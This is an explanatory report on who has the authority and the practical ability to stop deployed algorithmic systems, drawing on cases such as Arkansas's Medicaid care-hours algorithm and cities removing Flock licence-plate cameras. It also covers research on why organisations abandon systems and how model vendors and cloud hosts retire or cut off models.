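# Who can stop a deployed algorithm: the powers of owners, vendors and technical staff

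## What it means to discontinue an algorithm, and who is involved

Public agencies and companies use algorithmic systems to score, sort and make decisions, such as which benefit claims an inspector should check, how many hours of home care a disabled person receives, or which number plates a police camera stores. Some of these systems are machine-learning models, and others are rules that somebody wrote by hand and put into software. An organisation discontinues a system when it stops using it, whether because the system has grown old, costs too much or does harm. Usually several organisations are involved in running a system, and the organisation entitled to stop it is not always able to do so.

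### Abandonment and repair

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) defines *algorithm abandonment* as an organisation's decision to stop designing, developing or using a system because of its actual or potential harms. The decision can come before launch or years after it. The definition excludes systems discontinued for other reasons, such as the language model Anthropic retired in January 2026 because of the cost and complexity of keeping old models available (*An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*). It also excludes refusals by individuals that don't end a system, as when Amazon drivers put stickers over the AI cameras that watched them work.

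An algorithm is always abandoned by a particular party, and others may keep using it. Palo Alto dropped PredPol, a company selling software that predicts where crime will happen, while public records showed that PredPol still had contracts with dozens of other US cities. Johnson and colleagues count a product as abandoned if at least one customer has abandoned it, which is a sensible way to count cases but gives little indication of whether the product is still in use.

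*Repair* means changing a criticised system, or the rules for its use, while keeping it in operation. The health software company Epic did this with a model that predicts sepsis in hospital patients. After outside researchers found flaws, it released a second version with different inputs and a different target variable, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own data. Repair of this kind addresses complaints that a system works badly, but not objections to the system existing at all. Making a surveillance tool more accurate may even strengthen those objections.

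A shutdown can look permanent at first but be reversed soon afterwards. In written answers to the lower house of the Dutch parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Vragen van het lid Dijk (SP)*, 2024), the state secretary for tax affairs confirmed that the tax administration had switched off three risk models on 20 January 2021 because they might breach data protection law. A week later, it decided to switch them back on, after managers had weighed privacy against service and supervision and accepted the remaining risk. Experts then reviewed two of the models rule by rule, and an altered version of one went into use on 14 September 2023, more than two and a half years after the restart.

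### The parties

The *proprietor* is the organisation that runs a system and can decide to stop using it. If it bought the system under a contract rather than building it, it is also a *buying organisation*. The *vendor* supplies the system, or access to it. There may also be an *integrator*, a contractor that builds another company's model or software into the product the buying organisation uses. A *technologist* is an engineer, researcher, data scientist or product manager who builds, tests or operates the system, and who may work for any of these organisations.

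One organisation often fills several of these roles:

- Twitter was a proprietor that needed no vendor. It developed the algorithm that cropped users' photographs, ran it, and decided to stop using it.
- Anthropic is a vendor when it sells other companies access to its models, and a proprietor when it runs its own chat service on them.
- An integrator that builds another firm's model into hiring software and sells the result under its own brand is a vendor to the employer and a customer of the model's developer.
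- At ScatterLab, the Korean start-up behind the chatbot Lee-Luda, the technologists worked for the same company that ran the product. A city that buys a finished system may employ nobody who has seen the inside of it.

The EU's AI Act draws a similar line between the "provider" and the "deployer", which the Bundesnetzagentur, Germany's federal regulator for telecoms and energy networks, lists among the act's basic terms. A provider develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A public authority can be either one, so an agency that commissions a risk score and runs it under its own name is still a provider even if it hires someone else to write the code.

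The supply chain is often longer than these roles suggest. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes a product with at least four contributors, not counting whoever supplied the computing power or the original datasets. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) cites interview research in which engineers took responsibility only for the components they directly controlled. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) finds that, in hiring, the law assigns liability as if the employer controlled the whole system, which is not the case when several vendors are involved.

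In a hypothetical city, the benefits agency wants to catch fraudulent claims for rent support, so it buys case-management software from an integrator. The integrator has no scoring model, so it pays a vendor for one. When a claim comes in, the integrator's software sends the applicant's details to the vendor's servers. The vendor's model returns a risk score from 0 to 100, and the software holds every claim that scores above 70 until an investigator has looked at it. The city has a contract with the integrator but not with the vendor. It employs one engineer, who maintains the connection between the city's network and the software.

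### The right to stop a system and the ability to stop it

*Legal authority* is the right, under law, contract or internal rules, to order a system stopped. *Practical power* is the ability to make it stop or continue, with or without that right.

From 2016 Arkansas used an algorithm to set the hours of home care for disabled people on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. On 14 May 2018 a county judge, Wendell Griffen, barred the state from using it until officials had adopted the rules behind it with proper public notice. The state then needed another way to assess people, but the federal Medicaid agency wrote that it had approved no other method and would not approve one that left the hours to nurses' discretion. Federal money paid for about 70 percent of the programme. By mid-June, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported, the state had 870 unprocessed applications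 and could not carry out the annual assessments due for 1,360 participants.

Legal Aid of Arkansas, which had brought the suit, disputed that the state had no alternative. Its lawyer pointed out that nurses had set the hours before 2016 and that no federal regulation required an algorithm. So the state may well have had a *fallback procedure*, a way of doing the work once the system is off, but not one that its main funder would accept. The state then used this gap as an argument for switching the algorithm back on. It passed an emergency rule authorising the algorithm, and Griffen suspended the rule and held the department in contempt. On appeal the department argued that his order had itself created the emergency, and the state's supreme court found that the emergency rule had met his condition, as the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Arkansas eventually gave up the algorithm. According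 to Johnson and colleagues, it also paid a $460,000 settlement to three plaintiffs, to which interRAI, the outside organisation that had developed the algorithm, contributed nothing.

The Dutch data protection authority has a milder version of the same problem. It could order the tax administration to stop using two systems, but it is letting the timetable depend largely on how fast the administration can replace them. Staff use these systems to view taxpayers' data, and the systems do not score anyone. In 2025 the authority concluded that the tax administration should phase them out as soon as possible. One still has about 13,000 users, and the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2025), a letter from the state secretary to parliament, gives 2028 as the completion date for its replacement. The authority has called a ban from 1 December 2027 a real option, but only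 if a check around the start of that year finds that interim safeguards have not cut the risk enough.

Even an organisation that once did the work by hand may find it hard to return to doing so. Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, argues that staff lose the judgement they no longer practise, that workflows adapt to the system's categories, and that old scores stay in the records as if they were facts. This seems plausible, though the evidence is thin. One of the two cases is a recruiting tool that learned to mark down women and that Amazon then dropped, and Frimpong concedes that there is no verified account of how the tool affected Amazon's hiring afterwards.

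One person with the right access can stop a large system without having the authority to do so, as the case of Davis Lu shows. Lu was a software developer at a company based in Ohio. After a reorganisation reduced his duties and system access, he planted code that would lock out every user if the company ever disabled his account. When the company put him on leave in September 2019, the code ran and thousands of users around the world lost access. A court sentenced him to four years in prison in August 2025, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Who Deployed "Kill Switch" Code on Employer's Network Sentenced*. Because Lu was sabotaging his employer, and nobody had accused the company's network of harming people, his sentence is little guide to how a court would treat an engineer who switched off a harmful system out of conscience.

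People with practical control of a system can also keep it running after its owner has decided to stop it. Flock Safety supplies police departments with automated licence plate readers, which are cameras that record passing cars. Cambridge, Massachusetts, deactivated and removed 16 of these cameras in late October 2025. A month later, Flock's technicians installed two more, following a work order that should have lapsed with the account. The City of Cambridge's *Statement on the Flock Safety ALPR Contract Termination* (2025) calls this a material breach, and the city ended the contract over it.

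In 2026, police in Grass Valley, California, took down the city's Flock cameras after announcing in August that they would stop using them. Residents later saw a utility crew putting cameras back up. Flock said the cancellation had not yet gone through its systems, so its automated maintenance software had logged the missing cameras as equipment failures and issued replacement orders. The police had sent termination notices by email and certified mail and received no reply, according to CBS News' *Grass Valley police remove Flock cameras again after unexpected reinstallations*. If Flock's account is right, nobody there decided to override the city, and the cameras were replaced by default.

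### How a system ends, and who controls each ending

A system can stop because it is temporarily suspended, its contract expires or is terminated, the vendor withdraws service, the version is retired or the model is deleted. The owner has the most say over suspension and termination, and less over the others.

Suspension is the quickest way to stop an algorithm, and someone fairly far down the organisation can often order it. In Mountain View, California, the police chief turned off all 30 of the city's plate readers on 2 February 2026, after an audit found that federal and state agencies had accessed the city's data against its policies. The council voted to end the contract on 24 February, according to the City of Mountain View's *City Council Terminates ALPR Contract with Flock Safety* (2026). A suspension is easy to reverse and hard for outsiders to see. To calm residents' concerns, Dayton,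 Ohio, covered all 72 of its fixed cameras even though they were already inactive, Fortune (2026) reported.

Termination ends the contract, and it may take effect well after the system is switched off. Evanston, Illinois, deactivated its 19 cameras on 26 August 2025 (City of Evanston, *City Deactivates Flock Cameras & Terminates Contract*, 2025) but set the termination for 26 September. In the month between, its police could still search data that other agencies had collected and shared.

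Letting a contract expire requires less of everyone, since either side can decline to renew. Chandler, Arizona, announced in August 2026 that it would stop using 40 cameras and not pursue renewal, after a routine audit found use of the system that standard police work could not explain, according to the City of Chandler's *Chandler Discontinues Use of Flock's Automated License Plate Readers* (2026). A contract can also expire unnoticed. Bloomington, Indiana, let its contract lapse on 5 March 2026, and the mayor announced it six weeks later, as the B Square Bulletin's *Bloomington Flock camera contract expired March 5* (2026) reported.

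In a withdrawal of service, the vendor decides to close a customer's account or stop offering the product. If the system runs on the vendor's machines, the vendor can do this without the customer's help. Under Article 3 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act, "withdrawal" instead means keeping a system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Taking a system back from organisations that already have it, or disabling it there, is a "recall".

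The developer also decides when to retire a version. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) collects the schedules that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral publish, which give a shutdown date and a recommended replacement for each model. Customers that built on the old version have to switch by that date or lose the service. The developer may still keep the model after retiring it. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, and it still offers paying subscribers Claude Opus 3, which it has officially retired.

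Deletion destroys the model. Only whoever holds the files can delete it, though a regulator can sometimes compel them to. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, first required a company to delete algorithms in its 2019 settlement with Cambridge Analytica, and in 2021 it gave the photo app company Everalbum ninety days to delete its own. The remedy may be going out of favour. Hughes and Whitford (2026), in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*, quote one of the agency's commissioners describing deletion as among "the more extreme measures".

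Deletion is also hard to confirm from outside. The facial-recognition company Clarifai said in April 2026 that it had deleted three million photographs that came from the dating site OkCupid, along with any models it had trained on them. The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026) notes that derived models might still exist elsewhere. Once a model's weights are published or leaked, the developer can delete only its own copy. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) concludes that the developer then in effect cannot decommission systems that others build on those weights.

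In the invented city, rights and abilities fall out roughly like this:

| Party | Right to stop the risk score | Ability to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Agency director | Yes, for the agency's own use | Can tell staff to ignore the score; needs the engineer or the integrator to cut it off |
| City engineer | Only on instruction | Can block the connection to the vendor's servers |
| Integrator | As far as its contracts allow | Can take the score out of the software or swap in another vendor's |
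| Vendor | As far as its contract with the integrator allows | Can refuse the integrator's requests or shut the model down |
| Vendor's engineer | Only on instruction | Can shut the model down, given the right access |
| Court or regulator | Where the law gives it that power | None directly; the others have to comply |

Suppose the director orders a stop on a Friday and the engineer blocks the connection that afternoon. If the integrator designed the software to hold each claim until it has a score, no claims are released on Monday, including those that would have scored 5, and people's rent goes unpaid until somebody finds the setting that releases claims without a score. If instead the vendor retires the model version, the integrator may switch to the recommended replacement over a weekend without anyone at the city making a decision. Claims are still processed, but a different set of families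 scores above 70.

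## What studies of cancelled systems found

Two research teams have collected cases of organisations giving up algorithmic systems and looked for what the cases have in common. Johnson and colleagues followed 40 campaigns against company and government systems that critics considered harmful. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) lists 61 systems that public bodies had paused or cancelled. Business researchers have studied why organisations replace ordinary software that nobody is protesting about. They surveyed managers instead of collecting news stories, so their work covers systems that never made the news.

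### Forty campaigns against algorithms

Johnson and colleagues began with cases they already knew, then read every report filed before January 2024 in three databases of AI incidents, one of which covers Latin America. They also asked activists and fellow researchers for cases, and ran extra searches for countries outside the US and Europe. They chose 40 systems, aiming for a range of fields and enough public documents on each system to build a timeline. They stopped adding cases when new ones no longer revealed new kinds of event. By the time they wrote, 24 of the 40 systems had been cancelled in at least one place and 16 were still in use. Including the systems still in use was a good choice, since nobody can tell from cancelled systems alone how they differed from the others.

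The events on these timelines fall into six phases. In *discovery*, outsiders learn that a system exists or that it does harm. In *diagnosis*, they gather evidence by testing the system's outputs or tracing the decisions behind its design. In *dissemination*, the criticism spreads through the press, social media or street protest. In *dialogue*, critics and the proprietor respond to each other, which may happen in court or in Instagram comments. In *decision*, the proprietor chooses to repair the system, leave it alone or abandon it, though a court or legislature sometimes decides instead. *Death* covers the aftermath, including whatever the proprietor does for people the system has already harmed. Phases can repeat, occur in a different order or never happen, and Johnson and colleagues warn against reading them as steps for campaigners to follow.

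It can take about a week to go from the first criticism of a system to its cancellation. NEDA, a US charity for people with eating disorders, had run a chatbot named Tessa since February 2022. In May 2023 the broadcaster NPR reported that the charity had fired its helpline staff after they decided to unionise, and that it planned to send people to Tessa instead. Five days later an activist posted screenshots in which the bot gave advice that could trigger an eating disorder, such as counting calories. A vice-president of the charity accused her of lying, then withdrew the accusation. Two days after the activist's post, NEDA announced that it would shut Tessa down.

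The city of Pittsburgh and researchers at Carnegie Mellon University began a predictive policing pilot in February 2017 without telling residents, who found out from a research paper in October 2018. Students filed records requests and, in June 2020, started a petition that gathered 3,600 signatures. The city replied that the pilot had ended, and in September 2020 the council permanently banned predictive policing.

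Jordan's Takaful programme uses an algorithm to allocate cash to poor families. After complaints, the agency in charge stopped using the algorithm to set the amount each family got, but kept using it to decide who was eligible.

Johnson and colleagues compared the systems that fell within days with those that lasted for years, and drew out seven factors that seemed to matter:

- Consumer products fell faster than systems that an organisation used on people who often had no idea they existed.
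- What the proprietor wanted from the system mattered, because critics could campaign against a stated purpose. Some proprietors valued software because human staff had "too much empathy" to raise rents or cut hours of care.
- Stand-alone systems such as chatbots were much easier to drop than systems that other work depended on.
- Public notice before launch gave critics a chance to act early. Missouri made its plans for a home-care algorithm public in advance, and legal aid groups worked with nurses to estimate its effect on 1,200 patients.
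- Independent tests often triggered a decision to abandon, but outsiders could not run them on a tool that only social workers inside an agency could use.
- Proprietors answered criticism sooner when many people had seen it. Zoom responded to complaints that its virtual backgrounds worked badly for people with darker skin only once a tweet about it had gone viral. It then invited the tweet's author to a private call, so the public never learned what the company had promised.
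- Law could speed things up or slow them down. An outright ban on a type of system takes far less time and money than arguing in court from a law that nobody wrote with algorithms in mind.

These factors come from comparing timelines, which is a reasonable way to find candidates but a poor way to rank them. They also tend to occur together. Tessa, for example, was a standalone consumer product that anyone could test, so its quick end is equally good evidence for three of the seven factors.

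Most of the abandoned systems ended because an organisation that built or used them chose to stop. Few of these organisations publicly explained why, and most of those that did named harm as a main reason. Every case that went through a court or regulator took much longer, often several years, and required a lot of money and work from the challengers. In Idaho, lawyers for Medicaid recipients spent more than $40,000 on experts and 2,000 hours of their own time to reach a settlement.

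In this finding, "choice" includes decisions made under heavy pressure, such as Oregon's decision to drop a child-welfare tool two weeks after a critical Associated Press story. Courts probably get the hardest cases, because a proprietor that quickly gives in to criticism on social media doesn't get sued. Some of the delay in court cases may therefore come from stubborn proprietors rather than the legal process.

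### Sixty-one cancelled public systems

Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab studied only government systems. Between February and September 2020 they asked researchers and civil society groups in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the US for examples, and searched news reports and official documents for more. Of the 61 systems they found, 33 were in North America, 10 in the UK, 11 elsewhere in Europe and 7 in Australia and New Zealand. Just over half were in policing and justice, and another 12 were used to look for fraud in welfare and benefits.

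They then recorded every factor that had contributed to each cancellation:

| Factor in the decision to pause or cancel | Systems (out of 61) |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness, bias or discrimination | 13 |
| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
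| Political intervention | 8 |
| Problems with procurement or ownership | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| A company's decision to stop offering the system | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, or about 2.4 factors per system, so no row shows how many systems were cancelled for that reason alone. The 19 cases of "legal action" include nine in which city councils banned facial recognition or predictive policing, which leaves about ten lawsuits and formal complaints.

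Only 31 of the 61 cases involved systems that were definitely in use when the government stopped them. Another nine systems ended after a pilot, and three while officials were still investigating or developing them. The other 18 cases are pre-emptive bans or moratoria, mostly on facial recognition. In some of those places the police may never have used the technology, and in others they may have tried it through an outside company such as Clearview AI without the public knowing.

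Doubt about effectiveness was the most common factor, but proprietors in Johnson and colleagues' cases usually publicly cited harm. The two reasons are hard to separate. Fraud-detection systems in Michigan and Australia wrongly accused thousands of people of owing money, and an official could fairly say either that the systems did not work or that they ruined lives. Officials may also find it easier to admit that a system did not work than that it caused harm.

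Unlike Johnson and colleagues, Redden's team did not compare cancelled systems with surviving ones. Critical press coverage played a part in 24 cancellations, but many systems may have had equally bad press and stayed in use. The team also found some of its cases through press coverage, which would raise that number. The table is therefore more reliable as a list of circumstances that tend to accompany cancellation than as a measure of what causes it.

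The team also studied 12 of the cancellations in depth. They approached administrators, politicians, lawyers and activists, and interviewed 23 people. In some cases hardly anyone would talk, so the researchers relied on published documents instead.

### Why organisations replace ordinary software

Furneaux (2007), in *Time for a Change*, reviewed more than 1,000 articles in seven leading journals on business information systems and found only four that covered how systems end in much depth, compared with well over 100 on how organisations adopt them. Software doesn't wear out the way a machine does, so an organisation has a lot of freedom in deciding when to stop using it. Furneaux proposed a model of four forces that influence that decision.

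Organisational initiative favours stopping a system, because after a merger, a change of strategy or the arrival of a new executive, the system may no longer suit the business. Inertia favours keeping it, and comes from the money already spent, the routines staff have built around the system and its past success. Two other factors can favour either outcome. Organisations copy others they respect, both in keeping systems and in dropping them. A system also survives only while a strong enough coalition wants it, so it is at risk if users lose patience with it or the vendor withdraws support.

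Furneaux planned to interview senior technology executives and then send a questionnaire to a random sample from a directory of more than 25,000 organisations in the US and Canada. Each respondent would pick one system in use and estimate how much longer the organisation would keep it. The resulting survey asked senior managers in both countries about their intentions to replace a system. Those intentions were stronger when the system's capabilities fell short, when support for it was hard to get, and when it was loosely integrated with the organisation's other technology. Past investment made no clear difference, although theory and the interviews had suggested it would discourage managers from replacing a system.

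A later survey of 112 senior managers makes that last result less surprising. Furneaux and Wade (2017), in *Impediments to Information Systems Replacement*, found that managers were less inclined to replace a system when they thought replacing it was risky, and that heavy investment and complexity were both associated with a greater sense of risk. Past spending may therefore have an indirect effect, since a manager who is willing to write the money off may still fear what will break when the system is removed. This is only a plausible way to reconcile the two surveys, which used different models.

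The result on integration has held up better. Formby's 2014 master's thesis, *Determinants of packaged software discontinuance intentions*, applied an extended version of the framework to 103 South African organisations. Poor performance, poor fit with the organisation's needs and weak integration were the strongest predictors of a plan to discontinue. Johnson and colleagues reached much the same conclusion about dependencies from a separate set of cases. Probably the most solid finding in this literature is therefore that a system is harder to stop the more other work relies on it, whether or not anyone is campaigning against it.

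The surveys are a weaker guide to the rest of the problem. They measured what managers intended, and managers can plan to replace software for years without doing it. The surveys were also mostly about replacement, such as a company changing its payroll software, but a police department that gives up predictive policing may want nothing in its place. Managers considering an obsolete ordering system also don't have to answer to members of the public it has injured.

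### What the public record leaves out

Johnson and colleagues suspected that shareholder pressure and financial forecasts also influenced some of the decisions they studied, but they worked from public documents and could not check. Two papers from 2026 follow up on their work, and one tests this suspicion fairly directly.

Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, count any decision to stop building or using an AI system as abandonment, whatever the reason. They object that Johnson and colleagues treat abandonment mainly as a reaction to harm and so miss projects that end for lack of money or data. They searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies and found 91 in which an organisation had abandoned a system. They also surveyed practitioners and got 28 usable responses, which described 12 abandoned systems and five more that the respondents thought their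 organisation should have abandoned.

The reasons for cancellation were very different in the two sets. Ethical concerns contributed to 81 of the 91 database cases, while a shortage of money, expertise or computing power contributed to only four. Respondents named ethical concerns for three of the survey's 17 systems, a shortage of resources for nine and technical problems in development for 14.

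The database and the survey may differ on why systems were cancelled because they cover different stages. About 85 percent of the database cases had already gone into use, whereas practitioners placed only one of their 12 abandonments at deployment. Organisations may drop unbuilt projects because of cost and bad data, and shut down running systems because of the harm they do. This possibility makes it hard to defend the conclusion that money is the real reason and ethics the public one. The survey, with 28 respondents recruited through professional networks, is too limited to settle the question.

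Decisions about whether to go ahead with a project or stop it can be informal. Most respondents described no set process for making them, and many expected their organisation to come back to the project when it had more time or staff. Public explanations can also leave out ethical concerns. When Stanford took down Alpaca, a language model that critics had attacked for spreading misinformation, the university's spokesperson publicly cited only the cost of maintaining it, according to Chappidi and Singh.

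Pi, Lichner and colleagues (2026), in *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, analysed 43 disputes between the people an AI system affects and the organisations responsible for it. They took some of their cases from Johnson and colleagues' set, so any agreement between the two papers partly reflects the same events. Their main addition is the argument that how much the organisation would lose by giving in, and whether it has a replacement for the system ready, can matter at least as much as how visible the protest is.

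Four of their disputes ended within the year they began: those over Tessa, the Korean chatbot Lee-Luda, the algorithm that graded British school-leavers in 2020, and a Stanford formula for allocating Covid vaccines. In each, the harm was immediate, the responsible institution was obvious and a cheap alternative existed. São Paulo's authorities defended facial recognition on the metro partly by arguing that dropping it would cost more than keeping it. Because the four quick cases combined all these advantages with press attention, they don't show how much the cheap alternative contributed. But São Paulo's argument fits well with the software surveys, in which fear of replacing a system was a major reason for keeping it.

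The study by Pi and colleagues also suggests how patchy the public record is. A second researcher checked the coding of the 43 cases and disagreed with the first on 12, mostly because the second had found sources that the first had missed. These cases had been disputed in public, whereas a company that quietly switches off a model may leave no documents at all.

Johnson and colleagues had recommended interviewing the people who make these decisions. Neither 2026 paper did this. Pi and colleagues used public material, and Chappidi and Singh used an anonymous questionnaire. Redden's study comes closest, with 23 interviews from 2020.

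Two researchers in Finland, Marta Choroszewicz and Antti Rannisto, studied a project that nobody stopped. They spent nearly a year and a half with a public-sector team that was building a generative AI tool to help benefits staff navigate official guidance. *Generative AI projects persist in public administration*, from the University of Eastern Finland, describes how the team kept going even though the tool repeatedly fell short on accuracy and consistency. The researchers identified nine justifications the team relied on. Some were promises about the tool, such as lower costs and fairer decisions, and others were about the value of speed and experiment. The team treated each breakdown as part of the learning process. When the promises could not be met, the team attributed success to staff having the right AI skills and the organisation being willing to change.

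This is a single project, still in testing, but it adds a finding that the surveys of managers could not capture. Furneaux's model attributes inertia to past investment and settled routines. The Finnish tool had little of either, and it continued mostly because the team could explain each failure as a reason for more work.

Johnson and colleagues concede that their six phases may not describe the cancellation of generative and multi-purpose AI. Tessa is an easy case for the six phases because it had one job and one owner, NEDA, which could end the harm by turning it off. A general-purpose model serves many organisations and many uses, so critics of one use are more likely to win a restriction than a shutdown. Something similar happened at Character.AI, whose chatbots play characters that users talk to. Public interest groups coordinated several lawsuits over harm to teenagers, and the company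 responded by introducing age verification.

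## Who can technically switch the system off

Who can turn a system off within minutes depends mostly on the *hosting arrangement*, meaning where the system runs and who controls the machines. A customer may use the same model as a service on the vendor's servers, through an account with a cloud company, or as a copy on its own computers.

### Services on the vendor's servers

When a system runs on the vendor's servers, the customer's software sends each request over the internet with an *access key*, a secret string of characters that identifies the customer's account. The servers check the key, run the model and return the answer. If the vendor cancels the key, the next request fails. The customer can also cancel the key or stop sending requests, so either side can end the customer's use of the system within minutes.

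In the invented city, the integrator holds the key, so the city can't cancel it. Cancelling a key stops every product that uses it, so a customer that gives each product its own key can stop one and leave the others running. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* describes a downloadable report that breaks down a customer's usage by key and model.

Only the vendor can change the model itself, and the change can take effect without the customer installing anything. Google Cloud lets customers either name an exact version of its Gemini models or use an *auto-updated alias*, a name that always points to the latest stable version. A customer that named an exact version gets an error once Google retires it, which is disruptive but hard to miss. With an alias, the answers may change without anyone at the customer having a reason to check them. For a tool that scores benefit claims, the error is probably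 safer, as long as claims are not delayed while waiting for a score.

A vendor can also change which requests its interface accepts. In the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026, Anthropic removed three settings that control how varied a model's answers are. Software that uses this version but still sends any of these settings gets an error.

### Models in a customer's cloud account

Cloud companies also offer other firms' models. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers Anthropic's Claude in two ways. Anthropic operates Claude Platform on AWS and limits how many requests each customer can make. AWS operates Amazon Bedrock and sets the request limits there. A manager who knows only that the agency gets Claude through AWS can't tell which company could shut it down.

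AWS keeps each developer's Bedrock models in accounts that the developer cannot access, according to AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*. Anthropic therefore cannot turn Claude off there directly and would have to ask AWS to do it. AWS can also suspend a customer's access to any model, or to Bedrock as a whole. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* lists two grounds for suspension, which are breaking the applicable terms and failing to answer questions about suspected abuse. AWS emails those questions to the address on the account, so an organisation could lose its service if nobody reads that inbox.

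The customer's own administrators can act just as fast by writing an access policy that blocks requests to a particular model, or to every model outside an approved list. One AWS example allows staff to use only Amazon's and Anthropic's models.

AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS does not share Bedrock prompts or answers with the companies that supply the models, so Anthropic can't read the traffic to its Claude models there. With Claude Opus 4.8, AWS keeps no content at all. With Claude Fable 5 and its successors, customers must first agree that AWS may store what they send and receive for up to 30 days and may have people review it. Customers that don't agree get an error instead of an answer, though some can get an exemption. AWS attributes this condition to the model's provider, so Anthropic has a large say in who can use these models and on what terms.

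### Software on the customer's own machines

If a customer installs software on its own computers, its administrators can stop the program or shut down the machine. The vendor can also stop the program if it has built in a way to do so, usually a *licence check*. The program checks for a valid licence when it starts, or at set intervals, and won't run without one. Some programs check with a licence server run by the vendor, which can then cut a customer off at the next check. Others read a file with an expiry date. This works without a connection, but the vendor can't bring the date forward once the customer has the file.

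*Remote disabling* is more direct. The vendor sends a command or an update that turns the product off, either over a connection the software keeps open or in reply to the software's regular requests for instructions. Davis Lu's sabotage code worked on the same principle as a licence check, but it checked his own user account instead of a licence.

Built-in checks can also stop a system when nobody wants it stopped. If a vendor goes bankrupt and its licence server goes offline, the software may no longer start, even for a paying customer. A customer can guard against this by insisting on a licence file that works offline, but then the vendor can't use the licence server to stop the software if it is the first to discover that the product is dangerous.

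On a machine with no connection to outside networks, only an expiry date set in advance still works. Consistent with this, Anthropic told a federal appeals court in April 2026 that it has no "kill switch" for Claude once the Pentagon has deployed it, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). The vendor can still withhold updates, support and the next version. How much this affects the user depends on the product. A program that calculates benefits gives wrong answers the first time the rules change, but a model that summarises documents may stay useful for years.

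### Openly released weights

When a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download a copy, run it and retrain it. Whoever runs a copy decides when it stops. The developer usually can't see who is using the model or for what, and can withhold only its help and its next release.

Many users of open models still rent the machines that run them, and the owner can turn those machines off. In Bedrock, AWS stores suspicious traffic for OpenAI's other models but not for gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights OpenAI has published. AWS's general right to suspend access still covers gpt-oss. Customers that build their own versions of Amazon's Nova models and run them on its SageMaker service can also lose access to that service if they break its terms, according to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*.

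If a model's weights are open, a customer that loses one host can run the same model on another. Some developers want this protection. One thread on OpenAI's community forum is a request for the company to release the weights of its video model Sora 2 before shutting it down.

| Hosting arrangement | Who can stop it within minutes | Who can alter it | Who can see how it is used | What the vendor can withhold |
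|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's servers | Vendor or customer | Vendor | Vendor and customer | The whole service |
| Customer's cloud account, cloud company operating the model | Customer or cloud company | Cloud company, with versions from the vendor | Customer; for some models, cloud company | New versions, and its agreement to let the cloud company offer the model |
| Customer's own connected machines | Customer; vendor if it built in a way | Vendor, through updates the customer installs | Customer; vendor if the software reports back | Licence renewals, updates, support, next version |
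| Customer's isolated machines | Customer | Customer, using what the vendor supplies | Customer | Updates, support, next version |
| Open weights on the user's own machines | Whoever runs the copy | Anyone with a copy | Whoever runs the copy | Support, next version |

### How model companies retire versions

Model companies regularly withdraw old versions, so a customer can lose a system that nobody had complained about. Anthropic does this to free up computing capacity for new models. It emails the customers still using the old version, which works normally until the retirement date.

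OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud promise their business customers different amounts of warning:

| Company | Minimum notice | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six months for generally available models; three months for specialised variants and image models; as little as about two weeks for previews | GPT-5: notice on 11 June 2026, shutdown on 11 December |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | Claude Opus 4.5: notice on 23 November 2026, retirement on 22 January 2027 |
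| Google Cloud (May 2026) | No fixed minimum; Google announces the date once the next stable version is out | Gemini 1.5 Pro: Google retired each of its two versions exactly a year after release |

OpenAI doesn't always give six months' notice before shutting down a model, and it reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. On 14 October 2026, it announced that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, two older general-purpose models, on 14 January 2027. Its schedule gives no reason for the three-month notice, and a thread on the company's forum calls this a shutdown "without required notice". Consumers had even less time in early 2026, when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its ChatGPT app about two weeks after announcing the removal, while business customers kept their access (OpenAI, 2026).

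Anthropic's *Model Deprecations* policy used to promise more, with at least six months' notice and a guarantee at launch that a model would stay available for at least a year. All six retirement announcements since December 2025 have given 60 to 62 days' notice. The company still publishes an earliest possible retirement date for each current model, which for Claude Fable 5.2 is 9 November 2027. A customer that adopts a model at launch can therefore plan about a year ahead, but one that adopts it late may have only two months.

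Sixty days is probably enough for a start-up to swap one model for another, but it looks tight for a public agency that has to test the replacement, get it approved and retrain staff. The agency may not get the email, because the vendor sends it to the account holder, which in the invented city is the integrator.

Cloud companies often set their own dates for retiring models. AWS's *Model lifecycle* sets a notice period of six months or 45 days, depending on the model, for models launched on Bedrock since 7 September 2026. Once the notice period starts, existing customers may lose access after 15 days without using the model. An agency that runs an assessment once a year could therefore lose its model months before its official retirement date. For GPT-6.1 Sol, however, AWS applies OpenAI's retirement terms, including the exceptions for safety and compliance. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud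 company, gives 14 days' notice before retiring a model.

When a vendor retires a model, customers usually also lose any variants they have trained from it. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions on the same date as the base model. Some customers can keep using a model for longer. OpenAI may sell them dedicated capacity for it after the shutdown date, and AWS allows private arrangements between a customer and the model's developer.

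### Tessa

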